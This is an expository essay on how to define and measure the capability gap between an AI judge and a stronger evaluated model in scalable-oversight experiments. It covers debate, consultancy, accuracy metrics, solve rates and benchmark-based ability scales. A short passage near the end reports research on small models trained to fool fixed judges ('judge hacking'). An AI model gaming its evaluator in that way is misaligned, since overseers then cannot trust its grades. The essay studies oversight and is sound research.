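# Defining and measuring the capability gap in judge-degradation experiments

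## What a judge-degradation experiment measures

A judge-degradation experiment measures how much less accurate an evaluator becomes when the AI system it evaluates is more capable than the evaluator. The evaluator, or *judge*, can be a person or another AI model. It reads the output of the *evaluated model* and decides whether that output is correct or good. To count the judge's errors, the experimenter needs tasks with known answers, so that every output has a *ground truth*, meaning a correct verdict that does not depend on the judge. The experimenter also measures the *capability gap*, which is how much more capable the evaluated model is than the judge on a stated measure and set of tasks. Plotting the judge's accuracy against this gap gives a *degradation curve*.

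*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports an experiment with all of these parts. In one of its five pairings, the language model Qwen3.5-122B wrote solutions to competitive programming problems, and a smaller relative, Qwen3.5-35B, judged them. Working alone, the larger model solved 73.7% of the problems and the smaller one 65.2%. The gap was much wider in another pairing, which used the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of those puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Test cases determined which programs were right, and hidden target grids determined which puzzle answers were right. The judge saw only the problem, the proposed answer and any arguments the set-up allowed. The experiment tested whether those arguments help a weak judge. It was not designed to produce a degradation curve, but an experiment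 that was would need the same parts.

### Why the question arises

Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers have language models grade other language models, to score them on benchmarks (standard test sets) and to supply rewards during training. The models most in need of grading are the newest ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a new model is probably better than its judge in some ways. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *JudgeBench* that as models advance, their answers become more sophisticated and require a stronger judge.

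Dorner and colleagues prove that a weaker judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and someone uses its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. A's 15 wrong answers match the judge's and are marked correct, so A scores 95. B is more accurate but scores only 90, because a model loses a mark for every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong.

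Real models do not overlap so neatly, and the damage is milder. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B, which answers 79% of the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark correctly, to grade ten of the best models on that benchmark. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed. An experimenter who has true labels for some of the outputs can estimate the judge's bias and subtract it, but Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no such statistical correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half.

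### From sandwiching to weak models as judges

The experimental design goes back to 2021, when Ajeya Cotra suggested that researchers should not wait for AI systems that outperform everybody, because existing models already outperformed some of their potential supervisors. One example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any single clinician has read, along with much outdated and false material. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get reliable advice from the model, with clinicians checking the result only at the end.

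Cotra called this arrangement *sandwiching*, because the model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts who check the outcome. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned it into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. ("Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task.) Participants answered MMLU questions and questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which they had five minutes to consult. Unaided, they averaged 57% on MMLU and 49% on the stories. The model's best results were 66% and 67%. Participants who could chat with the model reached 75% and 77%, well below published estimates for experts of 90% and 93.5%.

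Those averages leave out two of the ten participants. Without help, one scored 84% on the exam questions and the other scored 89% on the stories, both higher than the model's scores. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because a sandwiching experiment needs people who lack something the model has. The decision was reasonable, but it shows how much a capability gap depends on who the judge is.

A sandwiching experiment tests whether a technique lets the weaker party do well despite a given capability gap, while a degradation experiment holds the technique fixed and varies the gap. Degradation experiments reuse the sandwiching setup with two substitutions. Bowman and colleagues had already replaced the experts with a dataset's existing answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) followed earlier debate studies in replacing the non-experts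 with weaker language models, which costs less and lets researchers iterate faster. In that study, four models of differing strength judged the arguments of Gemini Pro 1.5 on nine tasks, which took about five million model calls and would have been impossible to run with people.

A weak model may not be a fair substitute for a person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments alongside those of language models, and the two kinds of judge responded differently to the same sort of debate.

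### What the judge sees

In *direct judging*, the judge receives a task and an output and evaluates the output without seeing arguments for or against it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the usual forms, in which the judge compares two answers, scores a single answer, or grades using a reference solution.

In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer before the judge decides, and in some versions the judge can question the model. Kenton and colleagues distinguish an assigned form, in which the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half of the time, from an open form, in which it argues for the answer it chooses.

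In *debate*, two models argue against each other, usually for different answers, before the judge decides. Elasky and colleagues use a variant in which one model proposes and defends a solution, and a critic then agrees or objects.

The label "direct question-answering" can be confusing. In both of these papers, it means that the judge model attempts the task itself, with no output to assess. The result is the judge's solve rate, which is useful for measuring the capability gap but does not measure how well the model judges.

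The choice of whether to give the judge an answer key matters more. A judge with a key only has to check whether an answer matches the key, and a weak model can often do that for a much stronger one. The experiment tests whether a weaker judge can cope only if the judge has no key and has to work out whether the answer is right. The experimenter still needs the key to score the judge.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a correct reference answer can help a judge. Experts marked 1,200 model responses, mostly to questions in business and finance, and language models then judged the same responses. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two responses with only its own answer as a reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it could not.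 References written by the experts restored much of the lost agreement. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could even judge better with an expert's reference than GPT-4o could without one. An experiment that gives the judge an answer key may therefore find almost no degradation across a very wide capability gap, and we would learn little about weak judges from that result.

A judge's own beliefs can still affect its grades when it has an answer key. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges by replacing the correct reference answer with a wrong one. Grading reliability fell sharply because the judges disregarded the reference and relied on what they already believed. In a degradation experiment, the key would more often be correct and the judge mistaken. The paper's tests don't directly cover that case, but I would expect the same habit to cause errors there.

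### Counting the judge's errors

Raw accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the ground truth, is a bad measure for a judge-degradation experiment because it depends on both the judge's skill and the evaluated model's.

To separate them, split the outputs by whether they are really correct. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts. The *true-negative rate* (TNR) is the share of incorrect outputs that the judge rejects. If the evaluated model is right on a share $b$ of the tasks, then, as Dorner and colleagues write it,

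$$\text{raw accuracy} = b \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-b)\cdot \text{TNR}.$$

A judge that accepts everything has a true-positive rate of 100% and a true-negative rate of 0%, so its raw accuracy is $b$. It is 90% accurate on a model that is right 90% of the time, and 95% accurate on a better model that is right 95% of the time. Raw accuracy rises as the capability gap widens, even though the judge detects no errors on either model.

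*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}{2}.$$

The accept-everything judge gets 50% on both models, the same as a coin flip.

Some papers report *macro-F1* instead. Write TP and TN for the numbers of correct outputs accepted and incorrect outputs rejected, FP for incorrect outputs accepted, and FN for correct outputs rejected. Then

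$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}} + \frac{2\,\text{TN}}{2\,\text{TN}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}}\right).$$

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because raw accuracy would reward a judge that defaults to one verdict. Macro-F1 deals with that problem but has another, which shows up if we add a judge with some skill that accepts 90% of correct outputs and rejects 60% of incorrect ones, whichever model produced them.

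| Judge | Evaluated model is right | Raw accuracy | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 90% | 47% | 50% |
| Accepts everything | 95% | 95% | 49% | 50% |
| TPR 90%, TNR 60% | 90% | 87% | 70% | 75% |
| TPR 90%, TNR 60% | 95% | 88.5% | 64% | 75% |

The skilled judge tells right answers from wrong ones equally well in both of its rows, yet its macro-F1 drops by six points. A plot of macro-F1 against the gap would show degradation where there is none. This does not undermine the comparisons that Elasky and colleagues make within a pairing, where the same model supplies the answers under each format, but it would matter a great deal for comparisons between pairings.

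Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to both macro-F1 and raw accuracy on these grounds. They simulated 100,000 cases of choosing among three judges, where the best judge was the one that ranked five models most accurately. Balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, macro-F1 70.7% and raw accuracy 67.5%. The differences are modest, but balanced accuracy requires no extra computation.

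The accept-everything judge exaggerates a tendency that real judges have. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, reports that judges do better when the evaluated model does better, and that they tend to favour stronger models even when the answer is wrong. Raw accuracy can overstate how good such a judge is. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its side, it chose correctly on 84% of the questions that came without a source text, so a judge that always agreed with it would have scored 84% on those questions. Their assigned consultancy does not have this problem, because half of the arguments are for the wrong answer.

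Balanced accuracy also has weaknesses. The score stays the same if a judge becomes ten points better at accepting correct outputs and ten points worse at rejecting incorrect ones, although people usually worry about missed errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that the true-negative rate falls as the evaluated model gets stronger, so an experimenter should report both rates alongside their average. Strong models also make few mistakes to test the judge on. A model that is right 95% of the time gives only 10 wrong answers in 200, and those 10 determine half of the balanced-accuracy score.

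*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that a judge need not be more capable than the model it judges when the aim is only to detect a change in behaviour between two versions of that model, because the judge's blind spots cancel out if they are the same for both versions. The algebra in Collot and colleagues supports this. If a judge's error rates are fixed, they shrink a true difference between two models by the factor TPR + TNR − 1 but do not create a difference where there is none.

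I think the problem is the proviso that the judge's blind spots stay constant. Suppose two versions are each right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the correct outputs from both, but the newer version's mistakes are harder to spot, so the judge's true-negative rate falls from 80% to 60%. The judge then accepts 62% of the old version's outputs and 70% of the new one's, an apparent improvement of eight points even though accuracy has not changed. The assumption may well hold for a small update to one model, but a degradation experiment has to find out whether it holds as the capability gap widens.

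The experimenter first picks the tasks and the judging format, then decides how to quantify the capability gap and how to create it, whether by using a weaker model, withholding material from the judge, or recruiting non-experts. The experimenter then chooses a source of ground truth. After that, the experimenter has to rule out other causes of the same errors, chiefly harder tasks and mistakes that the judge and model share, before estimating how accuracy falls as the gap widens.

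## Measuring the gap by solve rates

The most direct way to measure a capability gap is to give the judge and the evaluated model the same tasks, have each work alone, and compare how many each one gets right. The experiment already has an answer key, so the only extra step is running the judge as a solver. The resulting gap applies only to those tasks, which suits the purpose because a model can be far better than its judge at geometry and no better at law.

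### Getting comparable solve rates

Language models can answer the same question differently between runs, so a single attempt per task gives a noisy solve rate. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, had GPT-4 and GPT-5 attempt every problem three times and averaged the results. Repeated attempts also show how consistent a judge is on each task, which the average hides. Suppose two judges each have a solve rate of 50%, but the first solves the same half of the tasks every time, while the second has an even chance on every task. The first judge has a dependable answer of its own for half of the outputs it will grade, and the second has one for none of them.

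It is a mistake to count a task as solved when any one of several attempts succeeds, because a judge grading an output cannot tell which of its attempts was correct.

Both models should get the same reasoning effort. Tan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge at three effort settings, and its accuracy on their 350 pairs of answers rose from 70.6% at the lowest to 80.9% at the highest. The effort setting alone can create or remove a gap as large as the one between two models. Equal token limits do not guarantee equal effort, because a model may stop early. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test built on structural-engineering problems, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 typically stopped reasoning well short of its limit on the tasks it failed and gave a complete but wrong answer. Experimenters should log the tokens each model uses as well as the limit.

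If the evaluated model can run code and the judge cannot, the gap in their solve rates reflects differences in both skill and tool access. Comparing skill alone requires giving both the same tools. If the judge will later have to work without them, the write-up should also report its solve rate without them separately.

Solve rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, count an answer that runs out of budget as unsolved, because models are more likely to run out on problems they cannot solve. Elasky and colleagues instead dropped questions that repeatedly exceeded the provider's output limit. Dropping questions tends to make the weaker model look better, but they excluded fewer than 5%, so the effect cannot have been large. Strict answer-matching can widen the gap for reasons unrelated to skill if the weaker model makes more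 formatting errors. Tan and colleagues found that automatic checkers had rejected correct answers over minor formatting, so they had a second model check each answer and discarded cases where the two disagreed.

Finally, the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard for solve rates to reveal a difference between judges. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) excluded GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, from part of their analysis because the best models failed too few of its questions. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (a post rewritten in June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal list four datasets they abandoned because their models had already reached the accuracy of the labels. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect solver scores about 95%, and a slightly weaker judge looks equally capable. Tasks that are too hard can also hide a difference,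 because two judges that solve none of them may still differ greatly in how close they came.

### Percentage points and log-odds

The simplest figure for the gap is the difference in percentage points. The alternative is the difference in log-odds. If the evaluated model solves a share $p_M$ of the tasks and the judge a share $p_J$, then

$$\text{log-odds gap} = \ln\frac{p_M}{1-p_M} - \ln\frac{p_J}{1-p_J}.$$

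The two figures roughly agree in the middle of the range and part company near the ends.

| Evaluated model solves | Judge solves | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 60% | 40% | 20 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 90% | 9 | 2.40 |

A model that solves 60% of tasks and a judge that solves 40% are 20 percentage points apart, while a model at 99% and a judge at 90% are 9 points apart. In log-odds, though, the second gap is three times as wide as the first. The second judge fails ten times as often as the model it grades, which the difference in points doesn't show. Log-odds are better for comparing gaps across task sets of different difficulty, because an easy set pushes both solve rates towards 100% and shrinks the difference in points whatever the models' abilities.

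Log-odds are noisy when solve rates are close to 0% or 100%. With 100 tasks, dropping from 99 solved to 98 changes the log-odds by 0.70, while dropping from 50 to 49 changes them by 0.04. At 100 out of 100, the log-odds are infinite. The usual correction adds half a success and half a failure to the counts, which gives 5.30, but that value depends as much on the correction as on the model. It makes sense to report the raw solve rates alongside the log-odds gap, so that readers can see when a large gap comes from only a few tasks.

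### Which tasks each one solves

Two averages leave open how far the successes overlap. Take 100 tasks of which the evaluated model solves 60 and the judge solves 40.

| | Both solve | Only the model | Only the judge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's successes are a subset of the model's | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Successes are independent | 24 | 36 | 16 | 24 |
| Successes overlap as little as possible | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

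The gap is 20 points in every row. It fixes only the difference between the two middle columns.

Two judges with the same solve rate, grading the same model, could differ in both their true-positive and true-negative rates, depending on how much their successes overlap with the model's. The evaluated model gets 40 tasks wrong, and the judge should reject those outputs. If the judge solves only tasks that the model also solves, it cannot solve any of those 40. If their successes are independent, the judge can solve 16 of them and compare its correct answers with the model's wrong ones. Of the 60 correct outputs, the subset judge can confirm 40 from its own work, while the independent judge can confirm only 24.

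Real pairs usually fall between the top two rows, since tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. An experimenter can show where a pair falls by publishing the four counts, which takes no further runs. However, using a single attempt per task will exaggerate the disagreement. If a model with a 50% chance of solving each task ran twice on the same 100 tasks, each run would solve about 50, and about 25 tasks would be solved only by the first run. The natural baseline is therefore the overlap between two runs of the evaluated model.

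### Does solving ability stand in for judging ability?

A solve-rate gap matters to a judge-degradation experiment only if the ability to solve a task is related to the ability to judge it. A simple argument that they must be related is that a judge with no answer key needs another standard of correctness, and the obvious source is its own attempt at the task.

Chen and colleagues turn this argument into a formula. Suppose the judge privately works out an answer, gets it right with probability $c$, and accepts the output only if the two answers match. Suppose also that there are $k$ possible answers and that the judge's mistakes spread evenly over the $k-1$ wrong ones, independently of the evaluated model's answer. The judge accepts a correct output whenever its own answer is correct, so its true-positive rate is $c$. It accepts an incorrect output only when it happens to have made the same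 mistake, which has probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. Averaging the true-positive and true-negative rates gives

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right).$$

Chen and colleagues state the result for the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, this equals balanced accuracy. A judge that solves 40% of four-option questions would reach 60% on this measure, and one that solves 25%, the rate expected from guessing, would judge at chance. With free-text answers, where two independent wrong answers almost never match, the formula reduces to $(1+c)/2$, and the judge that solves 40% would reach 70%.

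A judge can do worse or better than the formula predicts. It does worse if it is prone to the same mistakes as the evaluated model, because it then endorses more wrong answers. It can do better if an answer has an easy check, such as its units or one step of a proof. Chen and colleagues restrict the formula to single-answer tasks without such checks. In their measurements, judges performed at chance on research mathematics, where they could solve almost nothing, but were useful on factual questions and graduate-level science.

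*JudgeBench*, first released in 2024, gave early evidence for the link. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions repeatedly, kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and asked judges to pick the correct answer from a pair. They then had four of the judge models solve the same questions.

| Model | Solving, all | Judging, all | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
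| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

Overall, the four models rank in the same order on solving problems as on judging solutions. In coding, every model was much better at writing a correct program than at picking one out. In mathematics, the models were better at judging than at solving, with GPT-4o scoring 75.0% for judging and 58.9% for solving.

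The near-equality of the overall percentages is weak evidence because solving and judging are scored on different scales. A judge can guess between two answers, while a solver mostly cannot guess the answer to an open question. Tan and colleagues also marked a judge wrong if its choice changed when they swapped the order of the answers. The ranking is stronger evidence, but it covers only four models, and the coding result is based on only 42 pairs.

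Lin and colleagues looked at single questions instead of averages and came to a more sceptical conclusion. Eleven models judged answers that three other models had written, and also answered the questions themselves. For each question, let $G$ be 1 if the judge solved it, $J$ be 1 if the judge's verdict was right, and $A$ be 1 if the answer under review was correct. Judges lean towards accepting, so they do better whenever $A$ is 1, and correct answers also cluster on the questions that judges can solve. To remove that influence, Lin and colleagues computed the partial correlation

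$$r_{GJ|A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}.$$

Across eleven judges and three representative datasets, 25 of the 33 correlations were below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. Lin and colleagues infer that the two abilities are largely independent.

A correlation between two yes-or-no variables can be small even when the practical difference is large. For Llama 3.1 405B on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, the partial correlation was only 0.28, but its judging score on wrong answers was 0.60 when it could solve the question and 0.31 when it could not. On correct answers, the scores were 0.96 and 0.74. All eleven judges show the same pattern on that benchmark.

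Zhang and colleagues call the association strong, although their numbers are about the same size as the other study's, so the two studies differ mainly in how they describe a link of this strength. Their judges had to name the first wrong step in a worked solution or declare it free of errors. GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 34 to 46 points more accurate on problems they had solved themselves. The study's test statistics convert to correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.4.

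Zhang and colleagues' figures need some caution. GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the competition problems in their sample, which is so low for that model that the answer-matching may have been at fault. When a solution contained an error, neither model named the right step more than 10% of the time, though in one of their examples GPT-4 describes the annotators' error exactly and loses the mark because it numbers the step differently. Still, a model clearly can solve a problem and misjudge a solution to it. *Cliff* (2026), which measures each judge's solving and judging separately, also reports that strong solvers judged reliably but missed errors in about 10% of cases. Part of the link between solving and judging in all of these studies will reflect difficulty, since an easy task is easy both to solve and to judge.

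Lin and colleagues strengthened the connection by having the judge answer the question first and then grade with its own answer as the reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5. This helps explain the earlier result from *JudgeBench*, where the judges in the comparison were prompted to write their own answer before looking at the pair.

Writing an answer first can tie a judge's accuracy more closely to its solve rate without improving its judging. A judge that grades against its own answer will accept correct outputs when it solved the task and tend to reject them when it did not, so its verdicts almost necessarily depend on its own success at the task. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved judging only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions. Judges in degradation experiments are often weaker than that, and for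 them the method may make the solve rate a better predictor of judging accuracy while lowering that accuracy. Lin and colleagues also chose relatively strong models as judges and relatively weak ones to write the answers, the reverse of a degradation experiment.

### Five pairings with known solve rates

Elasky and colleagues cover the missing direction, since the evaluated model is the better solver in each of their pairings. They measured both solving and judging. The code tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, and the logic tasks were the 120 puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. In each pairing, the stronger model wrote the solution and played the critic. The gain from debate is the rise in the judge's macro-F1 over consultancy.

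| Tasks | Evaluated model and judge | Solve rates | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 8.5 | 0.40 | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | 13.2 | 0.55 | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 8.7 | 0.38 | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 50.0 | 2.46 | +14.0 |
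| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 31.7 | 1.33 | +15.7 |

The three gains of 14 points or more are statistically significant, and the other two are indistinguishable from zero. A commenter objected that macro-F1 also shifts with how readily a judge accepts, so Elasky and colleagues recalculated the gains in balanced accuracy. The gains barely changed: 14.3, −0.7 and 1.1 points on code, and 14.0 and 13.1 on logic.

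The solve-rate gap poorly predicts which judges benefit from debate, and on code alone it could not have predicted the outcome. Two of the three code pairings have almost the same gap, 0.40 and 0.38, but debate helped one judge a great deal and the other not at all. Debate brought no gain in the code pairing with the widest gap. Each code gap has a margin of sampling error of nearly 0.2 either way, so their order is uncertain, which makes it even harder to explain a 14-point difference with them. The logic gaps are far wider than the code gaps, and debate helped in both logic pairings.

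The judging scores do much better. This table shows each judge's results when it saw only the task and solution, its macro-F1 in the two formats with arguments, and the critic's own macro-F1, calculated from the published counts of its right and wrong stances.

| Judge | Accuracy, solution only | Macro-F1, solution only | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Critic's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
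| Qwen3.5-35B | 78.3% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Opus 4.5 | 63.0% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Debate helped where the critic classified solutions much better than the judge did alone. The critic's lead was 0.19 for Qwen3.5-35B, 0.18 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.12 for Opus 4.5. Debate had no effect for Qwen3-4B, whose critic led by less than 0.01, or for gpt-oss-20B, whose critic was worse than the judge. The critic is the evaluated model in another role, so its lead is also a capability gap between the same two models, measured on judging instead of solving.

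Some of the agreement between the judge's gain and the critic's lead is arithmetic, because a judge that simply adopts the critic's verdicts gets the critic's score. Three of the judges finished within about three points of their critics, which Elasky and colleagues attribute to checking. They had Claude Opus review the judges' written reasoning, though no person spot-checked its labels. On correct verdicts, the three judges that gained did their own verification 78% to 100% of the time. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from between 67% and 82% without a critic to between 16% and 31% with one, as it began to summarise the critic's speech instead of testing it. In the June post, however, Qwen3.5-35B's recall on code was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues concede that much of the benefit is probably rubber-stamping.

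The judging scores also test the idea that a judge's accuracy depends on its ability to solve the problem itself. The free-text version of Chen and colleagues' formula, $(1+c)/2$, predicts a balanced accuracy of 64% for Opus 4.5, 76% for Qwen3-4B and about 80% for gpt-oss-20B. The published error rates give roughly 62%, 73% and 77%, each slightly below the prediction, as expected of an upper limit. The comparison is rough because many different programs can solve one coding problem. The formula's predictions are far off for the other two judges. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight, which predicts 56%, but its balanced accuracy was over 70%. An ARC puzzle comes with worked examples, so a judge can test a proposed rule that it could never have found. Qwen3.5-35B, the best solver of the five judges, should have reached 83% but managed about 64%, because it rejected only around a third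 of the wrong programs.

Part of that pairing's shortfall came from the prompt. In a follow-up test, Elasky and colleagues removed instructions that told the judge to be suspicious and to build its own counterexamples, and its macro-F1 on solutions alone rose from 0.66 to 0.75. They also replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written the solutions, and left the solutions and speeches unchanged. This swap is the study's cleanest evidence of how the solve-rate gap affects performance, because it closes the gap while holding everything else fixed. Under the original prompt, the larger judge scored 0.80 on solutions alone, 14 points higher than the smaller one. Under the simpler prompt, the difference was only 4 points. With the larger judge, the gain from debate under the original prompt also shrank, from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge was already more accurate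 without it.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. The ARC puzzles are much harder than the coding problems, so the critic's lead is confounded with broader differences in capability. In both pairings where debate failed, the critic had no useful lead and the judge also stopped checking, so these data cannot separate the two possible causes.

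The June post adds three pairings on mathematics. The gpt-oss pair, which gained nothing from debate on code, gained 6 points of macro-F1 from debate over consultancy on mathematics. But its judge scored 0.750 when it saw the solution alone, 0.746 in debate and 0.682 in consultancy. Debate looked helpful because consultancy had made the judge worse. Whether a pair of models counts as a success depends on the tasks and the baseline, so a solve-rate gap measured in one domain should not be used as the gap in another.

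### When to measure which

The solve rate is a safer choice than judging accuracy for the horizontal axis of a degradation curve. It does not depend on the judging prompt or the verdicts, and experimenters can use it to select pairings before any judging takes place. If they defined the gap by judging accuracy and then plotted judging accuracy against it, the curve would slope downward even if the evaluated model's ability had no effect.

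Measuring judging directly is the right way to decide whether a particular judge can grade a particular kind of output. Based on solve rates, an experimenter would have rejected Gemini 3 Flash and trusted Qwen3.5-35B, and both decisions would have been wrong under the prompts that Elasky and colleagues used. Judging should also be measured directly when choosing a critic or a debate format, where the useful quantity is how much better the helper judges than the judge does. This measurement needs labelled outputs from the evaluated model, preferably on tasks that the main experiment will not reuse, so that a judge's bad luck on one set of tasks does not affect both the predictor and the result.

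Reporting both is useful because a wide gap can come from a strong evaluated model or from a poor judge, and the two call for different remedies. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against fixed judges and defined the gap as a difference in log-odds. How thoroughly the models learned to fool a judge tracked the judge's ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of that ability from the effect of the gap. If a study records each judge's solve rate and its accuracy on a common set of outputs, later analysts can at least try to separate them.

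## Measuring the gap by benchmark scores and Elo ratings

Solve rates come from an experiment's own tasks, so gaps are hard to compare between experiments that use different tasks. Public benchmark scores and Elo ratings offer a common scale. Many models already have them, so an experimenter can often look up scores for both the judge and the evaluated model without running either. But somebody else chose the tasks behind those scores, and a gap that is wide on those tasks may be narrow on the outputs the judge has to assess.

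### Ranks and single benchmark scores

A leaderboard rank doesn't show how far apart two models are in capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on one scale and found the ten best within about 0.2 units of each other, while GPT-5 was 0.88 units above GPT-4o. So a judge ranked tenth could be nearly as capable as the model ranked first.

The difference between two models' benchmark scores measures the distance between them, but like a difference between solve rates, it shrinks near the top and bottom of the range. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a recent study that found signs of saturation, meaning scores bunched near the ceiling, on nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. At the other end, Ho and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on the difficult mathematics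 problems of FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better.

Test questions also leak into training data, and a model that has seen them gets part of its score from memory. The gap therefore looks too wide if the evaluated model saw the questions and too narrow if the judge did.

Even an uncontaminated score can measure the wrong skill. Ho and colleagues found that some of Anthropic's Claude models score higher on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicts, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models show the reverse. If a Claude judge is compared with a Gemini model of similar overall ability, the choice of benchmark could determine which appears more capable.

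### Latent ability scores

Using many benchmarks at once reduces these problems. The method comes from educational testing, where *item response theory* estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions together from the pupils' answers. Two pupils who sat different papers, one hard and one easy, can be compared if other pupils sat both.

Ho and colleagues apply the idea to whole benchmarks. Each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

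$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is shallow when a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard tasks.

Converting scores to log-odds connects this to the solve-rate gap. The log-odds of a score are $\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$, so subtracting the judge's from the evaluated model's cancels the difficulty:

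$$\text{log-odds gap} = \alpha_b\,(C_M - C_J).$$

In this model, a given ability gap produces the same log-odds gap on an easy benchmark as on a hard one with the same slope. For example, GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65 and GPT-4o has an ability of 1.77. On a benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 2.2, their predicted scores are 86% and 15%. With the same slope and a difficulty of 0.8, they are 99.9% and 98%. The score gap falls from 71 percentage points to 2, while the log-odds gap is 3.5 in both cases.

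Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They left out models that had scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding a constant to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all while halving the slopes, changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the zero and unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

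The research group Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different units. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, reports that the index is anchored at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. A gap of 10 is half the distance between those two models on the index, but it would be nearly four times the distance from zero to GPT-5 on the original scale, so a write-up has to include the scale.

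#### How much one number can carry

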